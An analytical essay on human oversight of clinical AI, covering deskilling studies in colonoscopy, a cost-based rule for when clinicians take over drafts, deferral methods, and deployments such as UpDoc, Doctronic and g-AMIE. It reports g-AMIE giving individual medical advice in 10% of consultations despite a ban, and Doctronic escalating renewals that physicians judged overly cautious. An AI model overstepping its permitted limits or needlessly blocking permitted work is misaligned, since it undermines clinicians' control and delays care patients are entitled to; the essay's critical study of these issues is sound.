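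But plenty of clinical writing takes no thought. Radiologists already use templates that fill in the normal findings, and physicians copy medication lists from one visit to the next. Bainbridge points out that plants used to make operators keep a log to hold their attention, but that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. So making clinicians type more in the hope that they will think more would be a mistake. If clinicians lose something when software drafts the text, they probably lose it in the assessment and the plan, and much less in the normal findings.

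### What happened to colonoscopy in Poland

A clinician can rebuild awareness of a case by going back to the evidence, but a lost skill affects every later case too. Bainbridge argues that skills deteriorate without use, and that people recall knowledge less efficiently when they rarely need it. Months of monitoring may therefore leave a once experienced operator inexperienced.

The best-known test of this in medicine is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma is a standard measure of quality, and doctors with a higher rate prevent more cancers. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks suspected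 growths on the screen. From then on, they used it on some days and not on others as part of a trial.

Budzyń and colleagues looked back at colonoscopies that 19 doctors had done without AI in the three months before and the three months after AI was introduced. All were experts who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

| | Before AI arrived | Afterwards, AI off | Afterwards, AI on |
|---|---|---|---|
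| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| At least one adenoma found | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

Adenoma detection without AI fell by six percentage points, with a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5. If AI caused the fall, then in about 60 of every 1,000 patients the doctors missed adenomas they would previously have found. Detection of advanced adenomas, the most dangerous kind, did not change.

The last column of the table shows that even with the software on, the doctors found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than they had before it arrived, though this difference could be due to chance. AI may have damaged their skill and only partly made up for the damage. If so, as Budzyń and colleagues point out, trials that compare AI with unaided doctors at the same hospital may overstate its benefit, because the unaided doctors have got worse. Alternatively, the later patients may have had fewer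 adenomas.

The patients changed after Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022. The suspension freed the centres to take more people from their waiting lists, and the number of diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex and still found a fall, but they didn't know why more than a third of the patients had come for the examination or how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone caused the fall.

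Chance may also have exaggerated the fall. Groups with unusually good results in one period tend to do less well in the next, whatever happens in between. The centre with the highest initial detection rate, 39.7%, had the largest fall. Without that centre, detection fell from 24.7% to 20.2%, a change that was not statistically significant. But leaving out the centre that changed most would shrink the average fall whatever its cause. Similarly, detection fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five women doctors and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men.

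Three months is also a short time for doctors averaging nearly 28 years' experience to lose the ability to find growths. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to AI become less motivated and focused when they work without it. That would be a change of habit more than a loss of ability, and it might reverse quickly.

### The studies that found no loss

A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), tested whether detection recovers. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they had it and after the researchers took it away. The researchers counted colonoscopies with at least one polyp (a growth of any type) of 5 mm or more.

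| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group was significantly better or worse after AI than before it. The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the software, but the trial doesn't show that they learned anything lasting from it. Their apparent improvement, to 36.3%, disappeared once the analysis adjusted for differences between the doctors. Three of the seven, all with below-average detection at the start, did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, so the others counted for more in the average.

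The two studies conflict less than they appear to. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade after the software is withdrawn. The experienced Norwegians gained nothing from AI while they had it, so they may never have relied on it. The Norwegian trial was also too small to rule out a moderate loss, since the result for the experienced doctors is compatible with anything from a fall of about five points to a rise of about two.

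A three-year Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues found that doctors' detection in colonoscopies without AI stayed steady or improved, especially among doctors who were already good at it. Doctors may improve over three years for many other reasons, so this is weak evidence that AI does no harm. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about that study, reports that doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often in colonoscopies without AI, and suggests that the software may distract them with trivial growths.

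It is unclear whether beginners are most at risk. Bainbridge reports a concern that automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would never acquire. The little evidence from colonoscopy, however, favors training with AI. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared six doctors and found that those who had trained with AI later did better on quality measures than those who hadn't. Six doctors are too few to support a firm conclusion, and hospitals may have trained the two groups differently in other ways.

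Sánchez treats the Polish result as a signal from a single study, which is about right, although his review doesn't include the Norwegian trial. A hospital shouldn't assume either that AI will lower its clinicians' detection rate by a fifth or that their skills will stay the same.

AI drafting could well be worse for a doctor's skills than software that marks possible findings on a screen. A doctor who uses polyp-detection software still steers the camera, inspects the bowel and decides what to remove. A radiologist who skims AI drafts may stop searching images and composing reports altogether. But a radiologist who searches every image in full before signing gets nearly as much practice at finding abnormalities as before.

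### Why takeover is hardest when it matters most

Suppose a radiologist, late in a shift, opens the draft for a patient who has had complicated bowel surgery. The draft wrongly describes the rearranged bowel as a blockage. The radiologist sees that this makes no sense and takes over. They now need the surgeon's notes and the earlier scans, which they would have opened at the start if they had reported the case unaided. They have already spent several minutes on the draft, the surgeon is waiting, and they have to stop thinking about a blockage.

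A clinician who takes over may also be out of practice. A radiologist who reports 60 scans a day and takes over one in 50 writes about one full report a day, usually for a case the model handled badly. Bainbridge argues that anyone who takes over from an automated system needs to be more skilled and less busy than average, because something has already gone wrong. Automation tends to make that person less skilled and busier.

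Lack of practice can even stop a clinician from taking over. Bainbridge describes operators who step in, see the process behave oddly, and can't tell whether the system has a fault or they have misjudged their own action. A radiologist who disagrees with a sentence in a draft faces a similar doubt. The longer it has been since they reported that type of scan alone, the less reason they have to trust their own reading over the model's, and the more tempting it is to leave the sentence in.

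Clinicians have some advantages over pilots. The scan doesn't change while the radiologist thinks, and most reports can wait an hour while a colleague looks at them. Bainbridge recommends shutting a process down automatically where that is simple and cheap. The hospital equivalent is to hold the report and tell the referring doctor it will be late. This won't work for a suspected stroke, because the patient needs treatment immediately. A physician who rejects a drafted visit note the next morning has to rewrite it from memory or listen to the recording.

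### Keeping in practice

Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impossible. After the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) made a similar proposal in a letter, calling for scheduled periods of work or simulation with the AI off, and for separate audits of performance with and without it. They see the fall in detection as "skill reallocation", in which doctors practise a task less once a tool does it reliably and give more attention to other tasks. They think this becomes unsafe only if hospitals allow doctors to lose the skills they need to work without AI. In another letter in the same correspondence, Levartovsky and Kopylov recommend sessions without AI for trainees.

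These are sensible proposals, but neither letter includes a trial of them, and the Polish study casts doubt on unaided work as a remedy. After AI arrived, the doctors still did 47% of their diagnostic colonoscopies without it, probably far more than a hospital would schedule for practice, and their detection fell in those unaided colonoscopies. If AI caused the fall, frequent unaided work did not prevent it.

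One possible reason is that the doctors got no feedback, since nobody tells a doctor after a colonoscopy which growths they missed. Bainbridge argues that working knowledge develops only through use and feedback on whether it worked. If so, radiologists may gain more from reporting 20 old scans with known diagnoses than from reporting 20 new ones with AI drafts switched off. With old scans, a department can also choose rare conditions that a radiologist might otherwise not see for a year, and no patient loses the benefit of the AI.

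Working unaided on some new cases gives up little of the time that drafting saves. At Northwestern, where the published saving was 29 seconds per X-ray, reporting one X-ray in ten without a draft would reduce the average saving by about three seconds. For those X-rays, a department can have the radiologist write the report first and then show the AI's findings, so that the radiologist practises and the patient still gets a second check.

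For visit notes, a physician could let the software draft the history but write the assessment and plan themselves before seeing its version. The physician would then still make the decisions, and the laboratory experiments suggest that people lose most when they hand those over. This would take only a few sentences per patient, so a clinic could try it with half of its physicians and compare how well the two groups answer questions about their patients a week later.

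## When should a case pass from the system to a clinician?

A case should pass to a clinician when reviewing the draft would probably lead to more harm than working without it. That depends on how likely the draft is to be wrong, how many of its errors the reviewer catches, and how often the clinician would go wrong alone. Systems can estimate their own chance of error, but these estimates don't flag errors the system makes with high confidence. Several products therefore also have fixed limits that send a case to a clinician regardless of the system's estimated confidence.

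The decision to pass a case to a clinician is better made before the clinician opens the draft, because taking over late takes more time and leaves the clinician with a poorer understanding of the case.

### The takeover rule

Let p be the chance that a draft contains a harmful error, and d the catch rate. Let q be the chance that the clinician, working alone, makes an equally harmful error. L is the loss from a harmful error that reaches the patient's record, c_r is the cost of reviewing the draft, and c_t is the cost of doing the work independently. Reviewing then costs p(1 − d)L + c_r on average, and independent work costs qL + c_t. The clinician should take over when

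p(1 − d)L + c_r > qL + c_t

or, rearranged,

p > [q + (c_t − c_r) ÷ L] ÷ (1 − d)

In a hypothetical example, a clinician takes one minute to review a draft and three minutes to write a report independently. A harmful error is as bad as losing 1,000 minutes of the clinician's time, and the clinician working alone makes one in 3% of cases. If reviewers catch 60% of harmful errors, the clinician should take over when p, the probability that the draft contains a harmful error, is above 8%. At exactly 8%, the two options are equally good, because review leaves a harmful error in 3.2% of reports instead of 3% but saves two minutes per report. If reviewers catch only 25%, the threshold falls to about 4.3%.

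The time saved has little effect on the threshold unless the error is minor. Most people would consider a missed cancer far worse than 1,000 lost minutes, but however large L becomes, the threshold in the first case never falls below 7.5%. For serious errors, the threshold depends almost entirely on how well the clinician catches errors and works alone. If an error wastes just 20 minutes, the threshold rises to 32.5%.

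By the same reasoning, a draft is safe enough to go out unreviewed when pdL is no greater than c_r, because a review is then not worth doing.

| Catch rate | Review is worthwhile if p is above | Take over if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.11% | 32% |
| 60% | 0.17% | 8% |
| 25% | 0.4% | 4.3% |

Good reviewers make AI drafts useful across a wide range of cases. With weaker reviewers, the range is narrower, because more of the doubtful cases need a full independent report and more of the easy ones gain too little from a clinician's review and sign-off to justify the minute they take.

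### What the rule assumes

The rule's most important assumption is that the estimate of p is accurate. Suppose a system estimates a 4% chance of error for a group of drafts when the true figure is 12%. Clinicians would not take over, because 4% is well below the threshold. Reviewers who catch 60% of harmful errors would then miss about 48 in every 1,000 drafts, while clinicians working alone would have made 30.

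The rule also treats q and d as fixed, although both probably vary from case to case. Images that are hard for the model may also be hard for the radiologist. If q is 6% for these images, the threshold rises from 8% to 15.5%, because taking over helps less. But reviewers may also catch fewer errors in difficult images, which lowers the threshold again. Ideally, a hospital would measure both rates separately for each kind of case.

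Reviewers sometimes spoil correct drafts, which the formula leaves out. If they spoil 1% of correct drafts, the threshold in the main example falls from 8% to about 5.6%. The formula also counts only the clinician's time in c_r and c_t. On a night with one radiologist and 80 waiting scans, the two extra minutes for a takeover may delay the report on a stroke, so c_t can be far too low.

### Estimating the chance of an error

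Developers have four main ways to estimate p:

- Confidence scores. Software that looks for one finding usually gives a score, and a language model assigns a probability to each fragment of text it generates. Neither number is the chance of a harmful error. Someone has to check on cases with known outcomes that findings with a score of 0.9 are real about 90% of the time. A fragment's probability is even harder to interpret, because it also falls when there are many ways to word the same finding.
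- Repeated drafts. The software can draft the same report ten times. If six drafts mention a nodule and four don't, some of them must be wrong.
- Unusual inputs. A program can compare a new image with the images in the training data and flag, for example, a child's X-ray if the model learned from adults. But an ordinary-looking X-ray can still contain a faint nodule.
- Learned deferral. Developers can train a separate program on past cases to choose between the model and the clinician.

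CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow, 2023) is an early example of learned deferral. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a survey of systems that combine people and AI, describes its two steps. A predictive model interprets a medical image and gives a confidence score. A deferral AI then uses the score to decide whether to rely on the model's prediction or hand the case to a clinician.

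To build this kind of rule, developers need past cases with a known outcome, the model's score and a clinician's opinion. They can group the cases by score and compare how often the model and the clinicians were right in each group. Suppose that among X-rays with scores near 0.95, the model was right 98% of the time and radiologists 96%, while among those near 0.5, the model was right 60% of the time and radiologists 85%. A new X-ray with a score of 0.5 would then go to a radiologist. The score doesn't have to be an accurate probability, because it only sorts cases into groups. The comparison also prevents handovers when clinicians do no better than the model.

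Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022), in *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, added a measure of the model's uncertainty to learned deferral. For pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) on chest X-rays, their program deferred 36% of patients, compared with 69% without the measure. Both versions had an F1 score of 0.96, where 1 means no missed cases and no false alarms. This is a large improvement, but a radiologist would still have to read more than a third of the X-rays.

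The order in which the model and the physician see a case also seems to matter. *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* compared four arrangements for finding signs of acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe form of lung failure, on chest X-rays:

| Arrangement | Accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI first, physician if the AI is uncertain | 86.9% | 83.5% to 90.3% |
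| AI alone | 84.7% | 80.6% to 88.7% |
| Physician first, AI if the physician is uncertain | 82.4% | 78.1% to 86.2% |
| Physician alone | 80.8% | 76.7% to 85.0% |

When the AI went first, it could decide up to 79% of cases. If it decided that many, the whole gain over the AI alone came from the 21% left to physicians, who must have been about ten percentage points more accurate than the AI on those cases. So a physician who is less accurate overall can still improve the result by taking the right cases. However, the confidence intervals overlap considerably, and the ranking might change in another hospital.

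The same survey describes a more recent system by Strong and colleagues, in which a language model decides whether to defer an uncertain diagnosis and gives the clinician the main reasons for and against it. This could save the clinician time, but a clinician who reads the model's reasons first is not working independently, so q may be higher than it would be for a true takeover.

*DoC* (2026) covers the related decision of when a system following a conversation has heard enough to commit to a diagnosis, where deferring means waiting for more information. On 60 dialogues from simulated emergencies, the system was right in 70.0% of cases after 30% of the conversation, compared with 61.7% for a clinician with emergency medical technician certification. By the end, the clinician was right in 90.0% of cases and the system in 80.0%. With only one clinician, this is weak evidence about people in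 general, but it suggests that a handover rule may need to change as information comes in, because the model's early advantage may not last.

These methods were designed for one diagnosis at a time, but a drafted report contains many statements. If a report has 20 statements, each with an independent 0.5% chance of a harmful error, p for the whole report is about 9.5%, which is above the takeover threshold in the main example. Omissions are a bigger problem, because when a draft fails to mention a nodule, there is no sentence for the software to score.

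### Errors made with confidence

A confidence score usually comes from the same model that wrote the draft, so it can reflect the same mistake. If the model misclassifies a faint nodule as normal lung, it will leave the nodule out of the draft and also give a low score for a nodule. Ten repeated drafts may all omit it. The image may also resemble thousands of normal ones in the training data, in which case a check for unusual inputs won't flag it. Liu and colleagues found that, on some tasks, their models gave many patients the wrong diagnosis with high confidence.

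A rule that relied on Northwestern's drafts would have kept all nine of the urgent pneumothorax cases they missed away from a radiologist.

The damage goes beyond the errors that the rule fails to hand over. In the earlier example, 50 of 1,000 drafts contain a harmful error, and reviewers catch 60% of these and sign the other 20. Suppose the system hands over the 100 drafts it rates as least certain, and these include 30 of the 50 errors. Clinicians working alone on those 100 cases make three errors. If reviewers still catch 60% of the 20 errors in the other 900 drafts, they sign eight, and the total falls from 20 to 11.

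But the system made those 20 errors with high confidence, so they may be harder to see. Reviewers may also relax because the system has already removed the doubtful cases. If they catch only 25% of the errors, they sign 15, which brings the total to 18. Clinicians would then have written 100 full reports to avoid two harmful errors. If the score were useless and the 100 drafts contained only five errors, the total would be 21, slightly worse than with no handovers.

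Lowering the threshold doesn't solve this, because the system would have to hand over nearly every case to include its most confident errors. A check by a different model might help if the two models make different mistakes, and so might a comparison with the patient's earlier reports.

### One radiologist or two

The largest trial of a risk-based handover is MASAI, the Swedish mammography trial in which AI support raised cancer detection. In ordinary Swedish screening, two breast radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, according to Lund University, whose researchers led the trial, a risk score determined whether one radiologist or two read the mammogram, so every mammogram still had at least one human reader. The software also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists.

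*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the trial's interval cancers, which are breast cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. According to HealthDay (2026), there were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, or roughly 82 and 93 cancers in two groups of about 53,000 women each. The result met the trial's standard for being no worse than double reading, but a difference of 11 could easily be due to chance. AuntMinnie's headline, *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, has the result backwards, because there were fewer interval cancers with AI, and fewer is better.

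Comparing interval cancer rates is a much better test than checking whether a draft agrees with the signed report, because a missed cancer can be diagnosed later even if neither the software nor the radiologist noticed it at the time. If single readers had overlooked many cancers in mammograms with low scores, the AI group should have had more interval cancers.

The MASAI trial tested the risk scores and the marks together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Two radiologists still read some mammograms, depending on the risk score, so epocrates goes too far in describing the method as "AI-enabled single reading" and a possible alternative to double reading. MASAI also provides no evidence for leaving out the radiologist altogether.

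### Normal X-rays without a radiologist

In autonomous reporting of normal chest X-rays, software signs the report without a radiologist if its score for any abnormality is very low, and sends every other X-ray to a radiologist. This is attractive because many chest X-rays are normal and their reports are short and repetitive.

Under the rule in the table, if radiologists would have caught 60% of the errors, the software should complete a report alone only when the chance of a harmful error is below 0.17%, or about one in 600. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is that low, a hospital would need radiologists who hadn't seen the software's result to check about 1,800 of these reports in a row and find no harmful errors. This finding would apply only to the same version of the software and similar patients.

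A hospital whose reviewers catch only 25% of errors could accept an error rate of up to 0.4%. Careless review makes automation easier to justify because reviewers who barely look before signing protect few patients. The hospital could instead improve its review.

The developer's definition of "normal" also matters. If an old healed rib fracture counts as abnormal, fewer X-rays qualify as normal, and radiologists spend time on findings that make no difference. If it counts as normal, the software has to distinguish harmless abnormalities from important ones, which is harder than recognising a clear chest.

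### Insulin doses within a doctor's limits

Some companies avoid estimating p by restricting what the software may do. UpDoc is an app that tells adults with type 2 diabetes how much insulin to take. It received FDA clearance in December 2025, and the company announced it on 25 June 2026, according to HLTH's *UpDoc Debuts First FDA-Cleared Patient-Facing Clinical LLM for Insulin Management* (2026).

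The clinician sets the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood sugar targets and the method for adjusting the dose. The patient then reports readings, meals and symptoms by voice or text. As the law firm Steptoe explains, a language model handles the conversation, but a fixed algorithm calculates the dose, so the language model can't invent one.

The clinician also sets safety protocols for symptoms and for non-emergency low or high blood sugar. These are the natural points for a handover, although the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* doesn't list the events that send a patient back to the clinician. An emergency is outside the app's protocols and needs a person straight away.

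The public evidence is thin. The FDA's summary lists clinical studies as "Not applicable." The company submitted software documentation and tests in which patients and clinicians used the app without dangerous mistakes, and the FDA judged it substantially equivalent to d-Nav, an older insulin-dosing product. This is reasonable evidence that people can operate the app, but it doesn't show how often errors occur in the conversation. If a patient says their blood sugar is 116 and the software records 160, even an algorithm that works correctly will base the dose on the wrong number.

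The company can also change the limits under a plan the FDA approved in advance. It may raise or lower the maximum dose that clinicians can set, and redefine which symptoms the app recognises as signs of low blood sugar. Each change must pass the company's tests and keep the fixed dosing logic. But how the app defines a symptom may determine whether a clinician hears about it, so a small change to the definition deserves as much scrutiny as a change to the dose.

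### Prescription renewals in Utah

The company Doctronic has an agreement with the state of Utah that allows its AI to renew prescriptions. The *Doctronic Final Agreement* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026) lets the system renew a listed drug for 30, 60 or 90 days, but does not let it start a new drug or change a treatment plan. The list has about 190 drugs and excludes controlled substances and injections.

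The AI asks the patient questions and checks for warning signs, drug interactions and reasons not to take the drug. Medical Economics (2026) reports that it passes the case to a clinician when it detects something unusual or is uncertain, and that patients it doesn't clear can have a free video visit with a physician. A pharmacist can refer any renewal to a Doctronic physician, according to Healthesystems, which manages pharmacy benefits. The pilot therefore uses fixed limits, the AI's assessment of uncertainty and pharmacists' objections to decide which cases go to a clinician.

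Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results from the first five months, when a physician still reviewed every request. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated 28%. TechTarget lists complications and the need for new lab work among the reasons for escalation. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and 69% of the escalations, and considered the other 31% overly cautious.

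For every 1,000 requests, the AI recommended 720 renewals, and the reviewing physician wanted more information on about 65 of them. A second physician reviewed those 65 and usually sided with the AI, leaving about 22 that neither physician approved. Doctronic can therefore report that at least one physician agreed with the AI in 97% of cases. But the second review could only raise the agreement rate, because it didn't include the 655 renewals that the first physician had approved.

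In later phases, most renewals will go to the pharmacy before any physician sees them. If the physicians' judgment was right, between 22 and 65 of every 1,000 requests would be renewed without information that a physician would have wanted. The state reports that the disagreements involved mild risks, and its presentation to the medical licensing board, *Healthcare AI*, adds that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. This is reassuring about the typical case, but the reviewers worked for Doctronic and saw the AI's recommendation, so some of the agreement may be automation bias. The state has since begun an independent evaluation.

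Reviewers also judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, which could leave out something important. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) explains that a pharmacy record shows which drugs a patient collected, but not a new diagnosis of kidney disease or a specialist's decision to stop a drug. The Office considered requiring access to the full medical record but recommended only that Doctronic encourage patients to grant it. It argued that the list already excludes the drugs for which the record matters most, including those that need routine lab tests. The memorandum weakens this argument by proposing lab tests for several drugs still on the list, such as the blood thinner apixaban and the diuretic chlorthalidone.

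Accounts of the phases differ. Medical Economics says physicians review the first 250 decisions in each drug class, while Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes live review for the first 250 patients and later review for the next 1,000. Fierce Healthcare reports that the second phase will check only 10% of cases. Whether the 250 applies to each drug class or to all patients matters because 250 patients spread over 190 drugs would leave many drugs with one case or none.

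In April 2026 Utah's medical licensing board asked for the pilot's immediate suspension. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy refused in its *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026), because a physician still reviewed every refill. That was a fair answer for the first phase, but it is little evidence that the later phases are safe. The Office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a web page on the pilot's progress, reports no serious safety incidents after about three months, but also that outside testers who tried to misuse the system found possible vulnerabilities.

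### A physician before any advice

Google's g-AMIE passes every case to a physician. It interviews the patient by text but must not give a diagnosis or recommend treatment. When it has enough information, it drafts a structured note and a message to the patient, both of which the physician can edit. The physician then either sends the message or arranges to follow up with the patient directly.

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) tested g-AMIE with actors who played patients in 60 scenarios. Two groups of clinicians did the same interviews under the same restrictions. g-AMIE's questions covered 64.2% of the warning signs on the examiners' checklists, compared with 40.0% and 51.7% for the two groups of clinicians. Its leading diagnosis was correct in 81.7% of scenarios. Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that the test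 probably underestimates the clinicians, who were working in an unfamiliar way.

Despite the ban on advice, g-AMIE gave individual advice in 10% of consultations, even though a second AI component screened every message for medical advice and could revise messages up to three times. A limit that depends on a language model to detect advice is less secure than UpDoc's dosing algorithm, which doesn't have to interpret anything.

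The physicians' review was weaker than the interviews. They approved g-AMIE's message, with or without edits, in 93.3% of scenarios, but independent physicians judged the final decision appropriate in only half. The edits improved the quality of the diagnosis in about four of the 60 scenarios and made it worse in 13. Drafts spoiled in this way are a reason to pass cases to a clinician sooner, though the result also suggests that these physicians might have done no better alone. Requiring sign-off before any advice ensures that a physician sees every case, but the patient benefits only if the physician improves the draft or stops a bad one.

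In an earlier study, oversight took about 40% less of the physician's time than a full text consultation. This test included no real patients, so it doesn't show whether they would be as safe.

### Triggers that need no probability

Some events should send a case to a clinician even if the system puts the chance of an error close to zero:

- A new symptom. The 32-year-old with constant nausea in Dartmouth's example needed someone to ask about pregnancy, however plausible the draft's explanation was.
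- A conflict with the record. If a draft describes clear lungs and last month's report describes a nodule, one of them is wrong or something has changed. A program can detect the conflict without knowing which.
- An irreversible action. A clinician can correct a wrong date tomorrow, but not an unnecessary operation or a bleed in the brain after a dangerous combination of drugs.
- A patient's request. Patients may know something that the system never asked about, and they shouldn't have to prove that the software is wrong before they can talk to a person.
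- Missing information. If a safe decision requires a recent kidney test and there isn't one, a confident answer is worth little.

Utah's memorandum turns several of these into specific questions. Before renewing apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, which all make bleeding more likely, Doctronic would have to ask about unusual bruising, blood in the urine and signs of bleeding in the brain. It would also ask whether the patient had started aspirin or a similar painkiller, or had a recent or planned procedure. Any "yes" would send the request to a physician. The Office also proposed a physician visit after about 90 days, even if every answer was "no".

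Such questions catch some confident errors because they don't depend on the system's confidence in its own answer. They still depend on the patient's answers, and someone who takes ibuprofen for a sore knee may not think of it as a new drug, while a patient with a slow bleed may not have noticed anything. Asking about ibuprofen by name is safer than relying on a language model to spot a relevant remark in a long conversation. Developers also have to think of each danger in advance, so fixed triggers work better for narrow tasks such as renewals than for open-ended replies or imaging reports.

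Triggers also produce unnecessary handovers. In Utah, physicians judged the system overly cautious in escalating about 87 of every 1,000 requests, and Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. Some unnecessary handovers may be worth accepting. In the takeover example, an unnecessary takeover adds two minutes and a harmful error counts as 1,000 minutes, so avoiding one error would offset 500 unnecessary takeovers. But this holds only while there are enough clinicians to take the cases. If escalated patients wait a week for a physician, some will run out of their medicine, and the calculation should include that harm too.

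## How should a clinician be prompted to intervene?

Takeover rules remove some cases from review, but clinicians will still review most drafts, and most of those will be right. A prompt is any software feature meant to make the reviewer check a particular draft more carefully, such as a coloured warning, a request to record an opinion before the draft appears, or an alert from a second AI.

In randomised trials with written cases, confidence signals and step-by-step explanations each raised clinicians' scores by 7 or 8 percentage points compared with AI advice alone, though the evidence for explanations looks weaker on closer inspection. The best evidence from live care is for graded alerts that check the clinician's own work. Nearly every kind of prompt can itself be wrong.

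### A traffic light beside the advice

After their first trial showed that wrong advice misled AI-trained physicians, Qazi and colleagues in Lahore tested a remedy. They gave 72 physicians with AI training six written cases, each with a recommendation from ChatGPT-5.1 that the physicians could consult or ignore. Three recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. The researchers randomly assigned some physicians to see the recommendations alone and others to see them with a nudge, a change in presentation that leaves the decision to the physician.

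The nudge had two parts. The first was a line at the top of the panel stating how accurate ChatGPT is on standard medical test sets, so that physicians would expect some mistakes. The second was a numerical rating and a coloured light for each recommendation. To produce these, three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 in the trial's registered plan) each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the average set the colour:

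| Light | Average confidence of the three models | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Below ChatGPT's stated accuracy | Close scrutiny |
| Orange | Above it, but under 100% | Continued caution |
| Green | 100% | Less doubt, though a standard safety warning stays on the screen |

Blinded reviewers scored the answers much as in the first trial. Physicians with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a margin of error from 1.4 to 13.9. In the first trial, wrong advice in half the cases had lowered physicians' scores by 14 points, so the nudge may undo about half of that drop. This comparison is rough, because the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT and the second accepted physicians with as little as ten hours of training.

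The 7.6-point gain is an average over right and wrong advice, and a hospital would need to know how it divides between them. Half of the advice in the trial was wrong, so if the nudge made no difference when the advice was right, physicians gained about 15 points on the three wrong recommendations. If the lights also made physicians doubt good advice, and their score fell five points when it was right, they gained about 20 points on the wrong recommendations.

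In a clinic where only 5% of the advice is wrong, the first version would raise average scores by just under one point, and the second would lower them by nearly four. The second version could still be worth having, because wrong advice may do more harm than unnecessary doubt, but a hospital should ask for both figures before buying such a system.

Physicians saw the accuracy statement and the lights together, so the trial can't show which helped. The statement is easy to display, but it is the same for every case, and people tend to stop reading messages that never change.

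### When the light is wrong

The lights can mislead in both directions. Averaging the models' ratings hides disagreement between them, which is often the best sign that something is wrong. For example, suppose ChatGPT's stated accuracy is 80% and the three models rate a wrong recommendation at 95%, 95% and 60%. The average is 83%, so the light is orange, even though the 60% rating was a useful warning.

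A red light means only that confidence in a recommendation is below average. If ChatGPT is right 85% of the time and the models give a recommendation an 80% chance of being right, the light is red even if four out of five such recommendations are right. A physician who treats red as "wrong" will reject many correct recommendations.

A false green is more dangerous. It should be rare, because all three models must give a wrong answer with high certainty, but they were trained on much of the same medical text and may make the same mistake. GPT-5.1 was also meant to rate advice from ChatGPT-5.1, so one of the three models would be rating its own output.

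This overlap probably makes the lights look better in the trial than they would in practice. The researchers inserted the errors, so the text differed from what GPT-5.1 would normally write, and the model had a fair chance of marking it down. GPT-5.1 is inclined to make the same errors that ChatGPT makes on its own, so it may be less likely to mark those down.

A green light shown in error could do the same kind of harm as the missing marks in the Nottingham experiment, where experienced readers overlooked many cancers that they had found unaided. Showing only warnings might not help much, because readers may soon learn to treat no warning as an all-clear.

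Qazi and colleagues planned to compare the nudge's effects across colours, but six cases are too few to include many false signals. A better test would deliberately show green beside some wrong recommendations and red beside some right ones. A confidence signal is a kind of advice, and researchers have already run similar tests using deliberately wrong advice.

### Who should make the first assessment?

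Another approach is to have clinicians form an opinion before they see the system's. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared two orders of work with 70 US physicians, almost all specialists in internal medicine. Each had an hour for up to six written cases. In one group, a customised version of GPT-4 gave its assessment first. In the other, the physicians first answered without the system, using ordinary reference sources, and then pasted in their answers for a second opinion. Both groups could then see a summary of where the physician and the AI agreed and disagreed.

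| Arrangement | Average score | Average time per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physician, before seeing the AI's assessment | 75% | Not measured separately |
| Physician first, then AI | 82% | 688 seconds |
| AI first, then physician | 85% | 631 seconds |
| AI alone | 87% | Not applicable |

The three-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to the patient, physicians who saw the AI's assessment first scored 8.9 points higher, a statistically significant difference.

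The trial's conditions favoured AI-first work, so its result doesn't necessarily contradict the concern about anchoring. The AI alone scored higher than either group of physicians using it, and the researchers planted no errors. When the AI usually diagnoses more accurately than physicians, an order of work that makes them follow it more will raise their scores. In the mammogram-search experiments described earlier, people also did better seeing the computer's marks first when the marks were correct.

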